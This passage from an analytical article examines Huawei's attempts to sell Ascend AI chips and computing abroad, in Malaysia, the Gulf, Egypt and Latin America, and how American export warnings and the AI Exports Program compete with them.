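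The United States had no large 5G supplier to offer in Huawei's place. It pressed its allies to ban the company, and in February 2020 Attorney General William Barr suggested buying a controlling stake in Nokia or Ericsson. The leading suppliers of AI chips, by contrast, are American. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, pointed out that investors worldwide are now putting their money into Nvidia chips made by TSMC, which never happened with Huawei's rivals in telecoms.

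The comparison with phone networks does hold for some buyers. Many governments kept Huawei in their phone networks despite American warnings, because its equipment was cheap and already installed. Some of them now want a modest AI data centre of their own and dislike the conditions that come with American chips. They don't need the best chips, and Huawei can supply a few thousand accelerators even in a year of shortage.

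### What Huawei has offered abroad

Malaysia was the first country to announce that it would use Ascend chips, but the office of Teo Nie Ching, a deputy minister, quickly retracted her remarks about Huawei in May 2025. Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in the country.

That summer Huawei approached possible buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. According to Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets*, Huawei offered to sell only the older 910B, in quantities in the low thousands. It kept the better 910C at home and offered foreign customers remote access to CloudMatrix 384 systems in China. By then, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia had signed deals for more than a million Nvidia and AMD chips. TrendForce reported that the Emirates showed little interest in Huawei's offer, that Saudi Arabia was more receptive, and that nobody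 had signed a deal with Huawei.

Huawei's offers improved in 2026. In June the head of its Latin American cloud business said it was considering deploying Ascend chips in the region (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). It then bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. Stan (2026) reports in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that Huawei offered 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training models and another 600, either the same or the older 910B, for running them, all within 12 months. Egypt wants the data centres for military, surveillance and other government uses, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

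The 2,008 chips would have at most the computing power of about 1,000 H100s, or 300 of Nvidia's B300s. That is about 0.1% of the accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Stan says the sale could be the first confirmed Ascend export. It would show that Huawei can find a foreign buyer and deliver. No award had become public by early December.

Malaysia could place a much larger order. In September its government was leaning towards the 910C for a state AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. The number of chips is unknown, but at $8 million per CloudMatrix system, the whole budget would buy at most about 60 systems, or 23,000 accelerators, with nothing left for buildings or power. That would be about 5% of Huawei's expected 910C output for the year. Malaysia would be the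 first foreign government known to have chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones, but no decision had become public by early December.

Huawei can also earn money abroad without exporting chips. On 13 November a cluster of 950DTs opened in Shantou, on China's south coast, beside a landing station for undersea cables. It runs models for customers abroad and sends back only the answers, a business that Chinese officials call exporting tokens. The cluster cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc xây dựng trung tâm xuất khẩu năng lực tính toán*. IT之家's *全国首个昇腾 950DT 词元出海算力集群在汕头启用* reports the city's claim that its token trade grew from about 100 million tokens a day in April to 100 billion. About 170 chips could produce that volume at the 6,800 tokens a second that DeepSeek reached on one 950DT, though a larger model would need more. The city also cites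 foreign demand of 3 trillion tokens a day, but that is the amount customers registered, not the amount they used.

On 30 November, Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to customers overseas, two months after launching it in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. It is unclear whether the chips are in China or abroad, or how many of them are available to foreign customers. The launch fits Xu's remark about small volumes, but foreign companies can now try Huawei's current generation without importing anything.

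### The American warning against Ascend chips

Washington can compete with Huawei abroad without selling anything to China. One way is to make Ascend chips legally risky for everyone, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attempted on 13 May 2025 with its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*.

The Bureau reasons that any advanced Chinese accelerator was probably designed with American software or made on machines that depend on American technology. Huawei and its factory would then have needed an American licence to send the design to the factory and the finished chips back. If they had none, they broke American export rules. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows of such a violation to buy, use, finance, transport or service the goods involved. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that this covers companies outside the United States too. The Bureau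 told companies to presume that the prohibition applies to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and threatened fines, prison and the loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges would worry a foreign telecoms company most, because it could lose its supply of American chips.

The Bureau's announcement went further than the guidance, which warns only of a risk. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025), the Bureau declared that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates American rules. Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025) reported that China called it "unilateral bullying".

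The list does not name the Ascend 950, but the Bureau wrote that the list was not exhaustive, and the 950's TPP of 8,000 is well above the 4,800 at which the rules treat any chip as advanced. It is less clear whether the prohibition covers renting. It covers use, but the Bureau did not explain whether a company in Cairo that rents an Ascend in Shantou legally counts as using it, let alone a company that only buys the output of a model running on it.

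Malaysia's government is considering one of the chips on the list despite the warning. The Bureau could hardly enforce the warning there without hurting American interests, because if Washington punished Malaysia by cutting it off from American chips, Huawei would be the only large supplier left. The threat is more useful against private companies with American business to lose, such as banks and data-centre operators.

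### The American AI Exports Program

The United States can also compete by offering buyers something better. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up the American AI Exports Program, and in April 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose AI systems for sale abroad (*International Trade Administration's American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia (2026)*). Each proposal must cover everything from chips and data to models, cybersecurity and applications. If the department approves one, American officials present it to foreign governments as a standing offer. The companies may also get priority in export licensing and referrals to federal lenders, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

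The programme addresses two of the problems from 5G, the lack of an American product to recommend and the lack of government finance. By July it had drawn 78 applications, and the commerce secretary was to make the final choice (International Trade Administration, 2026). But it was not ready for its first real test, in Egypt. In late August, two months after the deadline for proposals, the State Department was still trying to bring Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft together in a rival bid, and Xi Jinping was due in Cairo the following week.

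American export rules also work against the programme. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that in July 2025, when Huawei was making offers in the Gulf, American officials had still not settled the conditions for selling Nvidia and AMD chips there. The remote access rule of November 2026 requires licences for most chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, and Huawei has courted buyers in Malaysia, Thailand and Latin America. Nvidia warned in 2025, when it argued against the AI Diffusion Rule, that companies will turn to competitors like Huawei if American platforms are absent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns U.S. AI hardware export rules could backfire*. That is a good argument for quickly licensing sales to Malaysia and Thailand, which the United States can do without selling chips to China.

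### How exports could still grow

Supporters of chip sales to China can accept all this and reply that 2026 is too early to judge. Huawei lacks chips to export mainly because it lacks memory, and CXMT is expanding. If Huawei reached the 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI roughly projects for 2030, a tenth of that would be 1.2 million to 1.8 million, at least as much as Chinese companies now rent abroad. Huawei also wants to expand abroad. According to The Straits Times, Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, told new employees in September that its chips should be able to run every AI model, in China and beyond, and the company leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology.

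Beijing may also let Huawei export chips before Chinese companies have enough. Huawei built its telecoms business abroad with sales in Russia, Africa and South-East Asia before it won large orders in Europe, so small early contracts may matter more than their size suggests. Selling a few thousand chips in Cairo would take little computing power away from China and would give Huawei an example to show other buyers. McGuire's point that China has to fill its own market first is true of large exports, but it doesn't rule out small sales like this.

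The sellers also reply that Chinese open models, which are popular abroad, could help Huawei sell its chips there. During 2026 models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and others at times led worldwide rankings of token use, according to Báo Mới. If a company such as DeepSeek tunes its next model for Ascend first, foreign buyers who want that model may find that Huawei's machines run it best and can run it from the day of release. Huawei could then sell the model, software and chips as one package, much like the American programme's.

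So far, the use of DeepSeek's models abroad has not led to wider use of Huawei's chips there, because the models and their serving software also run on Nvidia hardware. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, says that leading AI developers care less about CUDA than they did two years ago, ServerNews reported. If that is right, foreign developers can more easily switch to Ascend and back again, which weakens Nvidia's warning that a lost community of developers would be almost impossible to regain.

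A signed contract in Egypt or Malaysia would be the first sign that the sellers are right about exports, though it would prove little until the chips arrived and the buyer ordered more. Orders for tens of thousands of chips from companies that could also buy Nvidia's would be much stronger evidence, especially without cheap Chinese loans. Huawei would also have to export its current generation while waiting times in China were getting shorter, since otherwise Beijing would only be moving scarce chips from one country to another. The price of the 950DT should fall once memory is no longer short, so a drop would also suggest that the shortage was easing.

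For software, the sign that Huawei could take markets abroad would be a leading Chinese model that ran clearly better on Ascend than on Nvidia's chips for months after its release. Large numbers of foreign programmers would also have to start writing for CANN, Huawei's software platform for Ascend.
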